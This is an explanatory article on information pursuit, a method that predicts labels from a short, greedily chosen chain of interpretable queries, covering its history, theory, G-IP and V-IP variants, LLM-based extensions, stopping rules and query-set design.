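# Information pursuit: René Vidal and Donald Geman's framework for predictions that explain themselves

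## Predicting by twenty questions: the idea and its origins

Information pursuit is a machine learning method that predicts a label, such as the species of a bird or a patient's disease, from the answers to a short sequence of questions about the input. It chooses each question based on the answers so far. Because the prediction depends only on those answers, the list of questions and answers can serve as the explanation. The rule for choosing questions goes back to the mathematician Donald Geman's work on computer vision in the 1990s. Its use for explanation is more recent and comes mainly from Geman, René Vidal, Benjamin Haeffele and Aditya Chattopadhyay, who worked on it together at Johns Hopkins University.

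*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher, a yellow-bellied North American songbird, from a standard collection of pictures of 200 species. The method could choose among 312 yes/no queries about attributes such as wing colour or beak shape. The first five answers established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upperparts. Four species remained plausible. A query about the breast then discounted the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole, which have black breasts, and a query about the back separated the flycatcher, whose back is buff, from the Tropical Kingbird, whose back is greyish. After nine queries, the correct species had a probability of 99% and the method stopped.

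Those nine lines are the whole basis of the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can check each line against the photograph and see which answer eliminated which rival. The flycatcher took fewer queries than the collection's average of 14.7.

### Why not explain afterwards?

Most work on explaining neural networks leaves the network as it is and produces a post-hoc explanation, typically a score for each part of the input based on how strongly the output reacts to it. Vidal, now at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for building the explanation into the model instead. Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal (2025) began *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, a tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR, with the example of a brain scan. A black-box network gives a 98.6% probability that the patient has Alzheimer's disease, but the doctor wants a reason, such as atrophy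 in a particular region.

In his part of *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, Vidal acknowledges that the post-hoc approach loses no accuracy, since the network doesn't have to be retrained, but he objects that the explanations are unreliable. The best-known evidence concerns saliency maps, which shade each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a very basic test, that an explanation of a network should change when the network's weights change. Several popular methods failed it. Their maps hardly depended on the weights and behaved much like edge detectors, tracing the outlines of the object in the picture. Other researchers found maps that gave importance to features irrelevant to the prediction, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues also cite work in which an adversary manipulates a post-hoc explanation to hide a bias in the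 model. LIME, another widely used method, samples points around the input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs there, and its explanations can change a good deal with the sample.

A second complaint concerns the language of the explanation rather than its truth. Chattopadhyay's opening lecture used a saliency map for a picture that a network had labelled "brushing teeth". The map highlighted the area around the mouth, but even a perfectly accurate map of pixels doesn't show whether the toothbrush or the mouth mattered.

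The failed checks are evidence against particular methods, mostly those that use gradients, but they don't show that every post-hoc explanation is wrong. More generally, nobody knows the true explanation of a black-box prediction, so users can't directly tell a good explanation from a bad one. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the supposedly important features and measuring how far the score drops.

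An interpretable-by-design model avoids this problem by making the explanation a step in the computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want explanations in terms that suit the user and the task. A doctor, for example, might want to hear that a patient's chest pain is probably not a pulmonary embolism because the level of D-dimer, a blood marker, is low. They also want explanations to be short, made of simple units, and sufficient, meaning that the answers in them predict the label as well as the whole input does. The model computes its prediction from these answers alone, so the explanation is faithful to the computation.

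That guarantee covers only the step from answers to label. In the flycatcher case, a neural network used the photograph to classify the belly as yellow, and nothing in the nine lines explains how it did so.

Vidal also distinguishes information pursuit from the method closest to it, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts ("has horns", "has fur") and then computes the label from all of them, usually with a linear classifier. Vidal objects that a linear step cannot express every relation between concepts and labels, that a table of weights means little to people outside AI, and that every input of the same class gets the same explanation. The last objection seems a bit strong, since the weights are the same for a whole class but the concept answers they multiply differ between images. A concept bottleneck model does always use the full list, though, whereas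 information pursuit used nine of 312 queries for the flycatcher. Vidal's closing slides list the definition of interpretability among the open questions, so "the fewest understandable answers that suffice" is best read as a working definition.

### From following roads to giving reasons

The selection rule predates this argument and originally had a different purpose. In *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*, Geman and Jedynak (1996) wanted a program to follow a highway through a satellite image by examining only the necessary parts of the image. A user supplied a starting point and a direction, and the unknown "true hypothesis" was the road's position from there on. At each step the road could continue straight or bend five degrees to either side, so the number of possible roads tripled each time.

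Each test in this system was a matched filter, a small template that responds strongly where the pixels resemble a short segment of road. The program ran one test at a time, using a statistical model of how test results relate to road positions to choose the test that would leave the least uncertainty about the road on average. After each result, it updated the probabilities of the possible roads and solved this minimisation problem again, exactly, to decide where to look next. Geman and Jedynak called this strategy active testing and likened it to the parlour game Twenty Questions, where a good player divides the remaining possibilities with each question. The program tracked highways in southern France over distances of around a hundred kilometres without manual help, using images with a ground resolution of ten metres.

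To keep such calculations tractable, this line of work assumed that the results of different tests are independent once the hypothesis is given. The saving is enormous. Without the assumption, a model of twenty yes/no tests needs a probability for each of about a million patterns of results, under every hypothesis. With it, twenty numbers per hypothesis are enough, and each new result updates the posterior by one multiplication:

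$$p(y \mid a_1,\dots,a_k) \propto p(y)\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(a_i \mid y)$$

Here $y$ is a hypothesis and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the results so far. The assumption is often false. In a badly lit photograph, for example, the yellow may disappear from a bird's belly and throat together, whatever the species. A model that treats the two answers as independent evidence will become too confident.

Yuille and Coughlan (1997) analyzed the road tracker's twenty-questions strategy in *Twenty questions, focus of attention, and A**. They showed that it is often equivalent to a greedy variant of a standard search algorithm, one that explores the most probable paths first. They concluded that the strategy would be faster than the standard algorithm on some problems but might occasionally settle on the wrong answer, and that its running estimate of the probabilities might help detect when that happens.

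Geman was applying the same game to shapes. *Système de reconnaissance de chiffres manuscrits hors lignes*, a French paper on reading handwritten digits, cites a 1993 report by Geman and Jedynak titled *Shape Recognition and Twenty Questions*. Amit and Geman (1997) gave a fuller treatment in *Shape Quantization and Recognition with Randomized Trees*, where they classified handwritten digits and 293 typeset symbols. They already used the words "query" and "history" much as information pursuit uses them now. Each query tested whether an image contained a certain arrangement of tiny local patterns, such as one type north-east of another. At each point, their procedure picked, from a random sample of queries, the one that most reduced uncertainty about the shape given the history. Blanchard and Geman later studied the order of questions in such a game, from general ones that cover many explanations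 to precise ones that cover few.

People didn't need to understand the queries in these systems. The response of a road filter, or the presence of pattern 16 north-east of pattern 53, was just a means of reaching the answer efficiently. The closest precursor to the flycatcher case was a system by Branson and colleagues, which used the same collection of photographs and the same rule for choosing questions, but asked them of a human user. The questions therefore had to make sense to a person, though the aim was still to identify the bird.

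By 2021 the Johns Hopkins group was using the number of questions to measure how hard a task is. In the lecture slides *Semantic Information Pursuit for Multimodal Data Analysis*, Chattopadhyay, Haeffele, Geman and Vidal defined the "semantic entropy" of a task as the smallest average number of meaningful queries whose answers suffice to predict the label, and used it to rank image collections by difficulty. *Interpretable by Design* then made the list of queries and answers the intended output. In road tracking, fewer tests meant less computation, but in the bird experiment a network could supply all 312 answers for a photograph, and the reason to stop at nine is that a person can read that many. The queries now also have to mean something to the user, even where an obscure one would be more informative. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also dropped the assumption that answers are independent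 given the label alone, and learned a deep generative model that allows for hidden common causes such as lighting.

### The rule

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its label. The query set $Q$ is the fixed collection of queries from which the method may choose, and $q(X)$ is the answer to query $q$. The history $h_k$ consists of the first $k$ queries about one input, with their answers. The posterior $p(y \mid h_k)$ is the probability of label $y$ given that history; before any query it is simply how common the label is. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the label still is:

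$$H(Y \mid h_k) = -\sum_y p(y \mid h_k)\,\log_2 p(y \mid h_k)$$

It is zero when one label has all the probability, one bit for two equally likely labels and two bits for four. The mutual information between a query's answer and the label, also known as information gain, is the drop in entropy that one should expect from the answer:

$$I(q(X);Y \mid h_k) = H(Y \mid h_k) - \sum_a p(q(X)=a \mid h_k)\; H(Y \mid h_k,\, q(X)=a)$$

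The sum runs over the possible answers $a$. Information pursuit (IP) always asks the query with the largest mutual information:

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q \in Q}\; I(q(X);Y \mid h_k)$$

The history is initially empty, so the first query is the same for every input. Later queries differ between inputs only after their answers differ. When the method stops, it predicts the label with the highest posterior probability, and the complete history of queries and answers serves as the explanation. The rule is greedy, looking only one query ahead, because finding the strategy with the fewest queries on average is computationally intractable in general. Estimating the mutual information is also difficult when the histories are long.

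To illustrate the rule, suppose there are four species, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of this distribution is 1.75 bits. The query set has three queries: query 1 is "is it A?", query 2 is "is it A or B?" and query 3 is "is it A or C?". If we assume for now that every answer is correct, the value of a query is the entropy of its answer, so the best query is the one that divides the remaining probability most evenly.

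| History | Remaining species | Query 1 (A?) | Query 2 (A or B?) | Query 3 (A or C?) | IP asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 1/2, B 1/4, C 1/8, D 1/8 | 1 bit | 0.811 | 0.954 | Query 1 |
| Not A | B 1/2, C 1/4, D 1/4 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.811 | Query 2 |
| Not A, not B | C 1/2, D 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Query 3 |

Half the time the bird is A, and one query identifies it. A quarter of the time it is B, which takes two queries, and the remaining quarter of the time it takes three. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 queries, which is exactly the entropy. No strategy could do better, since a yes/no answer provides at most one bit. IP doesn't usually reach this limit. Amit and Geman note that even an optimal questioner who may ask about any subset of the labels can need, on average, up to one query more than the entropy. A real query set offers far fewer questions to choose from.

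Now suppose that the answer to "is it A?" is wrong 10% of the time. Yes and no are still equally likely, but 0.469 bits of the uncertainty about the answer now come from noise. The query therefore provides only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the species, the least of the three. IP instead starts with "is it A or C?", which provides 0.954 bits. It then asks "is it A or B?", which identifies the species whatever the first answer was, so IP never uses the unreliable query. The average number of queries rises from 1.75 to 2, and every prediction is still correct.

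So the rule automatically avoids unreliable answers, provided that the probability model has the error rates right. This is why Chattopadhyay and colleagues fitted their bird model to the answers the network actually gave, including its mistakes, rather than to the human annotations. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) studied the game with unreliable answers in *Twenty Questions with Noise*. They let the questioner choose any set and ask whether a hidden target lies in it, and proved that maximising the expected drop in entropy one step at a time is optimal in that setting. A questioner limited to a fixed list of understandable queries doesn't have the freedom to choose any set.

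### How this differs from a decision tree

The strategy in the table is a decision tree when drawn out in full, and ordinary tree-building programs also choose their splits by information gain. They differ from this strategy in where they get the probabilities, which they estimate by counting training examples. An ordinary program splits the training set on the first question, splits each part on the next, and estimates every later gain from the examples that have reached that point. The parts shrink quickly, and after enough questions the program is fitting chance patterns in a handful of examples.

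Amit and Geman ran into this problem when they tried to recognise ten digits using the combined answers of four small trees, each five questions deep. The combination is equivalent to one tree with twenty questions on every branch, so they had to estimate about ten million probabilities. With 20,000 training images per digit, the error was about 1% on the training images and about 6% on new ones. Averaging the four trees instead gave a 7% error on new images and needed only 1,000 training images per digit. They concluded that a tree's depth was limited by the need to estimate probabilities, not by computation or storage.

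IP takes its probabilities from a model of how answers and labels go together, learned once from all the training data, so even a history that matches no training example has a posterior. For each input, IP computes only the branch that the answers lead down, one query at a time, and never builds the whole tree. This makes very long branches possible. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues sorted news items by topic, using queries about whether a given word was present, IP needed about 199 queries on average. No one could store a full tree of that depth or find enough data to learn it, though a chain of 199 word checks is also very long for an explanation.

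Other ways of making trees more accurate tend to lose the readable path that IP is meant to preserve. A random forest averages many trees, so there is no single path to follow. A neural decision tree learns its own splits, and when Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked at the bird photographs that one such tree sent left and right at its first split, they could not tell what the split meant. IP keeps the path readable but depends on the model. If the model is wrong about which answers tend to occur together, IP will choose poor queries and report the wrong confidence in the result.

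## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

Information pursuit aims for short chains of queries, but it doesn't find the shortest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues first wrote down what the shortest would be. A strategy $\pi$ is a rule that looks at any history and either picks the next query or stops. Let $E_\pi(X)$ be the query-answer chain it produces for input $X$, and $|E_\pi(X)|$ the number of queries in that chain. The ideal strategy solves

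$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,|E_\pi(X)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(p(Y \mid X),\; p(Y \mid E_\pi(X))\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The constraint compares the label probabilities based on the whole input with those based on the answers alone, and allows an average gap of at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the answers have to be sufficient. A larger $\varepsilon$ trades some information for a shorter explanation. If $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that is zero only when the two distributions agree, then the chain may leave at most $\varepsilon$ bits more uncertainty about the label than the whole input does.

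The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. A strategy is an entire decision tree, and the value of the first query depends on the best continuation after each possible answer. The 312 yes/no queries about birds allow about $3 \times 10^{17}$ trees of depth three. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) point out in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that it is NP-hard even to approximate the best strategy to within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of possibilities. IP therefore picks one query at a time.

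### What the greedy rule costs

In 2022 Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that IP is close to optimal, but only in a special case. If the input determines the label, and the query set contains every yes/no function of the label, then IP needs between $H(Y)$ and $H(Y) + 1$ queries on average. No strategy can average fewer than $H(Y)$, so IP averages at most one more query than the best strategy. The bird query set doesn't contain every such function, because it covers only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{60}$ ways to divide 200 species into two groups. The proof left open whether IP is close to optimal for such restricted query sets. There was reason to doubt it, because Loveland had shown in 1985 that for some query sets the greedy rule needs at least $n/16$ times as many queries as the best strategy, where $n$ is the number of labels.

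Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, argued that realistic query sets are rarely this bad, because they mix coarse queries with fine ones. They assumed that at every step, until the label is known, the chosen query has a probability of "yes" within $\delta$ of one half. If the label also determines every answer, the average number of queries is at most

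$$\frac{H(Y)}{h(\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta)}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability $p$. Each query then supplies at least $h(\tfrac12+\delta)$ bits, and there are only $H(Y)$ bits to collect. Even at $\delta = 0.4$, where the best available query splits the probability 90 to 10, the bound is only about twice the entropy. It can't be improved without further assumptions, since they also constructed a case in which IP needs exactly this many queries.

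On the bird attributes, $\delta$ was 0.22 and the entropy was 7.64 bits. IP needed 7.70 queries on average, below the bound of 8.93. Two older bounds gave 17.44 and about 162. These runs used cleaned annotations, in which all birds of a species have the same attributes. That probably explains much of why IP needed more queries, 14.7 on average, when a neural network answered them from photographs.

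For unreliable answers, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assumed that each true answer flips with the same probability $\alpha$, independently of the label and of all other errors. The bound becomes

$$\frac{H(Y)}{h(\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta)-h(\alpha)}$$

With the bird numbers and a 10% error rate, it rises from 8.93 to about 20 queries. It also limits the confidence one can ask for, because the assumption cannot hold for a target above about 97% with these values of $\delta$ and $\alpha$.

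These results are useful, but $\delta$ isn't known in advance for a new query set. The bird experiment measured it by running IP and recording how evenly the chosen queries split the probability. The noise assumption is also strong. Errors can depend on each other, as in the badly lit photograph, and answers are less reliable for some species than for others.

Golovin and colleagues had studied such dependent errors in 2010, and their result is much less reassuring. They treated each noisy set of answers that a label can produce as a separate version of that label. For example, two patients with the same disease may have different symptoms, but the questioner needs to identify only the disease. They then constructed a case in which choosing queries by information gain about the label performs very poorly.

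Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely diseases, numbered in binary, and each has two equally likely versions, 0 and 1. One query reveals the version. Each of ten others reveals whether a different binary digit of the disease's number equals the version. Together these eleven queries identify the disease, but at the start no single one provides any information about it. The query set also contains "is it disease 1?", "is it disease 2?" and so on, each of which provides a little. The greedy rule therefore asks these one by one, which takes more than 500 queries on average. In general, the greedy rule in this construction needs on average at least $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times as many queries as the best strategy, where $n$ is the total number of versions across all labels.

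This doesn't contradict the 2024 bounds. The hidden version affects ten answers at once, so the errors aren't independent, and the greedy choices split the probability about as unevenly as possible.

Golovin and colleagues proposed a different greedy rule, EC². It considers every pair of versions with different labels and weights each pair by the product of their probabilities. It then picks the query expected to eliminate the most total weight, where a pair is eliminated once at least one of its members is ruled out. On average, EC² needs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times as many queries as the best possible strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest version, and this holds even when errors are correlated. However, the program has to keep track of every version, and the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of queries. In simulations of identifying which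 economic theory governs a person's choices between lotteries, a faster approximation of EC² clearly beat information gain when the theories had fixed parameters, but information gain did marginally better when the parameters were uncertain.

The greedy rule is probably fine for most lists of visible attributes, but risky where answers matter mainly in combination. If the designer knows of such a combination, the simplest fix is to add it to the query set as a single query.

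### Computing the choice with a generative model

Generative IP (G-IP), the 2022 version, computes the mutual information from its learned model of answers and labels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues represented the hidden common causes by a latent variable $z$, a vector of unobserved numbers. The answers are independent once both the label and $z$ are fixed:

$$p(\text{all answers}, z, y) = p(y)\,p(z)\prod_{q \in Q} p(q(x) \mid z, y)$$

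A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, learns this model. During training, its encoder infers plausible values of $z$ from a full set of answers and the label, and its decoder predicts each answer from $z$ and the label. G-IP then uses the decoder in a loop:

1. For every label, it draws many values of $z$ that fit the history, using Langevin sampling. This method moves $z$ in small steps towards values that make the history more probable, and adds random noise to each step so that the samples cover the plausible values instead of settling on one.
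2. It averages the decoder's predictions over these samples, which gives the probability of each answer to each query under every label.
3. It computes the mutual information for every query and asks the best one.
4. It multiplies each label's probability by the probability of the received answer under that label, and rescales the results to sum to one.

The last step applies Bayes' rule, as in the road tracker, except that the probability of an answer now depends on the earlier answers. If the earlier answers suggest a dark photograph, the samples of $z$ shift towards dark photographs, and a missing yellow throat becomes weaker evidence.

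Overlapping image patches violated the independence assumption, because two patches can share pixels. For those queries, Chattopadhyay and colleagues modelled the individual pixels and multiplied their probabilities within each patch. Sampling takes the most computation, with about 12,000 samples per query for both birds and images.

### Training a network to choose

IP uses the generative model only to find the best next query. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a network, the querier, to pick that query directly. In variational IP (V-IP), the querier receives a history $s$ and picks a query $q$. A second network, the classifier, receives the history with the new answer added and outputs label probabilities $\hat P$. The two networks train together to minimise the expected KL divergence between $P(Y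 \mid X)$, the label probabilities given the whole input, and $\hat P$.

Nothing in this objective mentions mutual information, but for any fixed history it splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Y|X)\,\|\,\hat P)\big] = I(X;Y \mid s) - I(q(X);Y \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Y|q(X),s)\,\|\,\hat P)\big]$$

The first term is all the information the input still holds about the label, and it doesn't depend on the query. The last is the classifier's error, which vanishes when the classifier outputs the true posterior. Only the middle term is then left to optimise, and it has a minus sign, so the best querier maximises mutual information, which is exactly the IP rule. In the earlier four-species example, with a perfect classifier, 0.75 bits of uncertainty would remain after "is it A?", 0.80 after "is it A or C?" and 0.94 after "is it A or B?", so training would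 push the querier towards "is it A?".

In practice, $P(Y \mid X)$ is unknown, so V-IP uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training labels, which is minimized at the same point. Picking one query is also an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so V-IP makes the hard choice when computing the loss but substitutes a smooth version when computing the gradient.

The proof also requires the training histories to include every history that IP would encounter, and these aren't known in advance. V-IP therefore starts with random histories. For each training example, it draws a length between zero and the size of the query set and reveals the answers to that many randomly chosen queries. Later, the current querier generates the histories, so that the networks train on histories like those that occur in use. This second phase improved the trade-off between accuracy and length on most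 datasets. Using querier-generated histories from the start often gave slightly better results still, but it is much slower because the querier must run once for every query in every history.

Ian Covert and colleagues developed a closely related approach in parallel, in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023).

### Which version to use

G-IP and V-IP differ most clearly in speed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, G-IP took about 47 seconds per query and V-IP took 0.11 seconds on the same server. At roughly five queries per digit, G-IP took about four minutes per digit and V-IP about half a second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged V-IP over five runs but ran G-IP only once, because one pass over the 10,000 test images took weeks.

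They plotted each method's accuracy against the average number of queries and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A high score means high accuracy after few queries. Two of the methods, RAM and RAM+, used reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to learn which actions to choose. RAM receives a reward only after the final query, based on how well the classifier then predicts the label, while RAM+ receives one after every query.

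| Task | Random queries | RAM | RAM+ | G-IP | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| News topics | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

G-IP is slightly ahead on three tasks and V-IP on two, so V-IP gives up little performance for its speed. Reinforcement learning does worse than both on every task. On news topics, with 1,000 queries to choose from, RAM fell below random selection. The suggested reason is that RAM trains its classifier jointly with a selection policy that works poorly with so many options, whereas the random baseline uses V-IP's classifier. V-IP also gets a training signal for each query, which probably helps, though nobody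 has isolated this effect.

For medical diagnosis, the generative competitor was BSODA, a related system, instead of G-IP. Both use a variational autoencoder to choose queries. On SymCAT-200, a set of synthetic patients with 200 possible diseases, V-IP was right in 68.1% of cases after 20 queries, compared with 55.6% for BSODA and 54.8% for the reinforcement learning method REFUEL. With 400 diseases, V-IP's lead over BSODA was smaller, with 51.3% of cases correct compared with 44.6%.

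The ranking changed on two small datasets of real online consultations, each with about 500 training cases. On MuZhi, BSODA reached 72.6%, REFUEL 71.8% and V-IP 70.6%. On Dxy, BSODA reached 81.1% and V-IP 80.6%, a gap well within the variation between V-IP's runs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had expected this pattern, because a generative model's assumptions, if roughly right, can make up for a lack of data. The evidence for it is thin, but it makes sense to try a generative model when there are only a few hundred examples and a slow answer is acceptable, and to default to V-IP otherwise.

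### When a language model makes the prediction

A language model can supply label probabilities without any task-specific training, but they are often badly calibrated: labels given a 90% probability may be correct much more or less than 90% of the time. Entropies computed from such probabilities are a poor guide to the next query. For example, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that in games of Twenty Questions about animals, the model's estimated entropy hardly fell as the answers came in.

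Their method, C-IP, measures uncertainty by counting the labels that remain plausible. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a probability threshold using examples with known labels. The prediction set $C(X)$ contains every label above the threshold, and the threshold ensures that the set includes the true label with a chosen probability of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ now denotes the permitted miss rate. This works even if the model's probabilities are wrong, although a poor model will produce large sets. A known inequality connects the size of the sets to entropy:

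$$H(Y \mid X) \le \lambda_\alpha + (1-\alpha_N)\log \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$$

Here $\alpha_N$ is slightly smaller than $\alpha$, and $\lambda_\alpha$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$, the number of labels and the number of calibration examples. C-IP chooses the query whose answer should leave the smallest prediction set on average. If one query would leave about eight animals and another about four, it chooses the one that leaves four.

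The inequality is fairly loose. For 20 animals, 100 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the constant alone is about one bit. This constant is the same for every query, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the query with the smallest upper bound may not have the smallest entropy. There are also far too many histories to calibrate each separately, so C-IP uses one threshold for each history length. It therefore guarantees coverage only on average over sampled histories of that length.

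In the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, had to identify one of 20 animals within 20 questions. The competing method, Uncertainty of Thought, simulates several questions ahead but accepts only yes/no answers.

| Method | Answers | Average queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thought | Yes/no | 13.57 | 57% |
| IP with the model's entropy | Yes/no | 11.40 | 31% |
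| C-IP | Yes/no | 11.87 | 37% |
| IP with the model's entropy | Free text | 10.04 | 65% |
| C-IP | Free text | 10.58 | 83% |

Much of C-IP's advantage over Uncertainty of Thought comes from free-text answers, since ordinary IP also improves with them, from 31% to 65%. A fair test of the prediction sets compares C-IP with ordinary IP using the same kind of answer. C-IP then gained six points with yes/no answers, which is within the variation over five runs, and 18 points with free text, though ordinary IP's free-text results varied a great deal between runs.

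Chan and colleagues also tested C-IP on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions in which one language model plays the doctor and another the patient. C-IP was more accurate than IP at every number of queries in internal medicine and paediatrics, but about equally accurate in neurology. The neurology prediction sets missed the true answer more often than intended, probably because only 36 cases were available for calibration. The test was easier than a real consultation in that the doctor model's queries came from the facts in each patient's record, so the record always covered them.

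### When to stop

Ideally, the method stops when the answers to the remaining queries can't change the posterior, but checking this directly would mean asking them all. Builders use one of three substitute stopping rules.

A confidence rule stops when the most probable label reaches a threshold, such as 99%. It suits tasks where the input determines the label, as with clearly written digits. On an ambiguous input, no label may ever reach the threshold, and the method then uses every query in the set. The rule also depends on the posterior being well calibrated. With a 99% threshold, V-IP was right on 97.1% of MNIST digits, 91.6% of KMNIST characters and only 67.2% of news items. V-IP may have used every query on some inputs without reaching 99%, but it averaged 20 of 676 queries for KMNIST and 196 of 1,000 for news, which suggests that most inputs did reach it. A builder should therefore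 choose the threshold by measuring accuracy on held-out data, and shouldn't report the 99% to users as the chance that a prediction is right.

A stability rule better suits tasks where some uncertainty remains even after every answer. G-IP's version stops when no query offers more than $\varepsilon$ bits of information. This can stop too early when answers matter only in combination. If the label is "yes" exactly when two independent, evenly split answers differ, neither answer is informative alone, and the rule would stop before the first query. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore required the information to stay below $\varepsilon$ for $T$ further queries, with $T$ chosen by cross-validation. In this example $T = 1$ is enough, but $T$ must be at least 2 if the label depends on whether an odd number of three answers are "yes".

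V-IP doesn't compute mutual information, so its stability rule uses the drop in the posterior's entropy after each answer, and stops when that drop stays at or below $\varepsilon$ for a set number of steps. A surprising answer can raise the entropy, for instance by moving the posterior from 90% on one label to an even split between two. If the formula is implemented literally, this negative drop counts as stable, although the posterior has just changed a lot. Using the absolute value of the change in entropy avoids this.

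The third option is a fixed budget, such as the 20 queries in the diagnosis experiments. It makes methods easy to compare, and it suits settings where a patient or another person will answer only so many questions. But easy cases get unnecessary queries, and hard ones end with a prediction that the answers don't yet support. A builder can reduce these problems by using a confidence or stability rule to decide when to stop, with the budget as an upper limit, and by showing the final posterior so that the user can see when the limit cut the questioning short.

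## Writing the questions and getting them answered

Someone has to supply a query set, and an answerer that can answer every query in it for a new input, before information pursuit can begin. The selection rule doesn't improve either one, so choosing the next query well doesn't help if the queries mean little to the user or the answers are poor.

### What a query set needs

The queries should be clear to the user, their answers should be sufficient for the task, and they should allow short chains of queries. The set must also exclude any query that asks for the label itself, because the single query "which species is this?" meets all three requirements but doesn't explain the prediction.

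A rough check of sufficiency is to train an ordinary neural network on all the answers and compare it with the best network that sees the raw input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported both figures in 2022 for their three kinds of query set:

| Task | Query set | Network given all the answers | Best network given the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3×3 image patches | 99.2% | 99.8% |
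| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 3×3 image patches | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3×3 image patches | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| Bird species | 312 attributes | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 1,000 words | 71.5% | 86.5% |

The networks also differ in design, so the queries don't account for all of each gap. The patches together cover the entire image, so the only information lost is what disappeared when the researchers converted the greyscale pictures to black and white. That loss is enough to make some shirts look like pullovers. The word queries lose the most information because they record which words occur but not their order.

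The word queries also lead to long chains. A news item contains on average only 8.6 of the 1,000 words, so almost every answer is "no". A query about a typical word can provide at most about 0.07 bits of information, the entropy of its answer, whereas a query about an attribute shared by half the remaining bird species can provide a full bit. In one example, IP used 125 queries to classify an item as travel, and the decisive ones were the few answered "yes", such as "visit" and "york".

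With image patches, the difficulty is keeping the explanation clear, because larger patches shorten the chain of queries but give the user more pixels to look at. The answer to a patch query is the whole pattern of pixels at a fixed place in the image. In black and white, a single pixel has two possible patterns, a 3×3 patch has 512 and a 4×4 patch has 65,536, so one answer about a large patch can reveal much more. On MNIST, IP needed 21.1 queries on average to reach 99% confidence with single pixels, 9.6 with 2×2 patches, 5.2 with 3×3 and 4.6 with 4×4. The number of pixels in the explanation rose from 21.1 with single pixels to 54.7 with 4×4 patches.

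Single pixels and large patches both make poor explanations. A single black pixel means nothing to most people, and a large patch contains several features without showing which one mattered. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose 3×3 patches, which are large enough to show a piece of an edge. The experiment also shows that comparing query sets by chain length alone can be misleading when their answers differ in size.

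### Letting a language model write the queries

The bird attributes are much clearer than patches, but experts had to choose them, and annotators had to answer 312 queries for each of 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million answers in all. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write the queries instead. They asked it to list useful visual attributes of each class, with their values. For the blue jay, the reply included "Size: Medium", which became the query "medium size". Their query sets ranged from 300 to 45,000 queries.

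Such lists contain duplicates, irrelevant items and class names. Other methods filter these out, but Chan and colleagues argued that IP doesn't need to, because it passes over queries that add little or no information. After a query about whether a bird is tiny, one about whether it is small adds almost no information. A query about red cars has the same answer for every bird, so it provides zero bits.

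The argument is weaker for class names. Among 200 equally likely species, "is it a blue jay?" provides only 0.045 bits, so IP won't select it early. But if only the blue jay and one other species remain, and they are equally likely, the same query provides a full bit. IP may well finish with it, which would make the explanation for predicting "blue jay" circular, so it still makes sense to delete the class names.

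### The labelling bottleneck

Each query needs an answer for every image. A set of 4,523 queries would need more than five billion answers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Chan and colleagues got their answers from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The embeddings of an image and a phrase that fits it tend to have a high dot product. The answer to a query was the dot product of its embedding with the image's.

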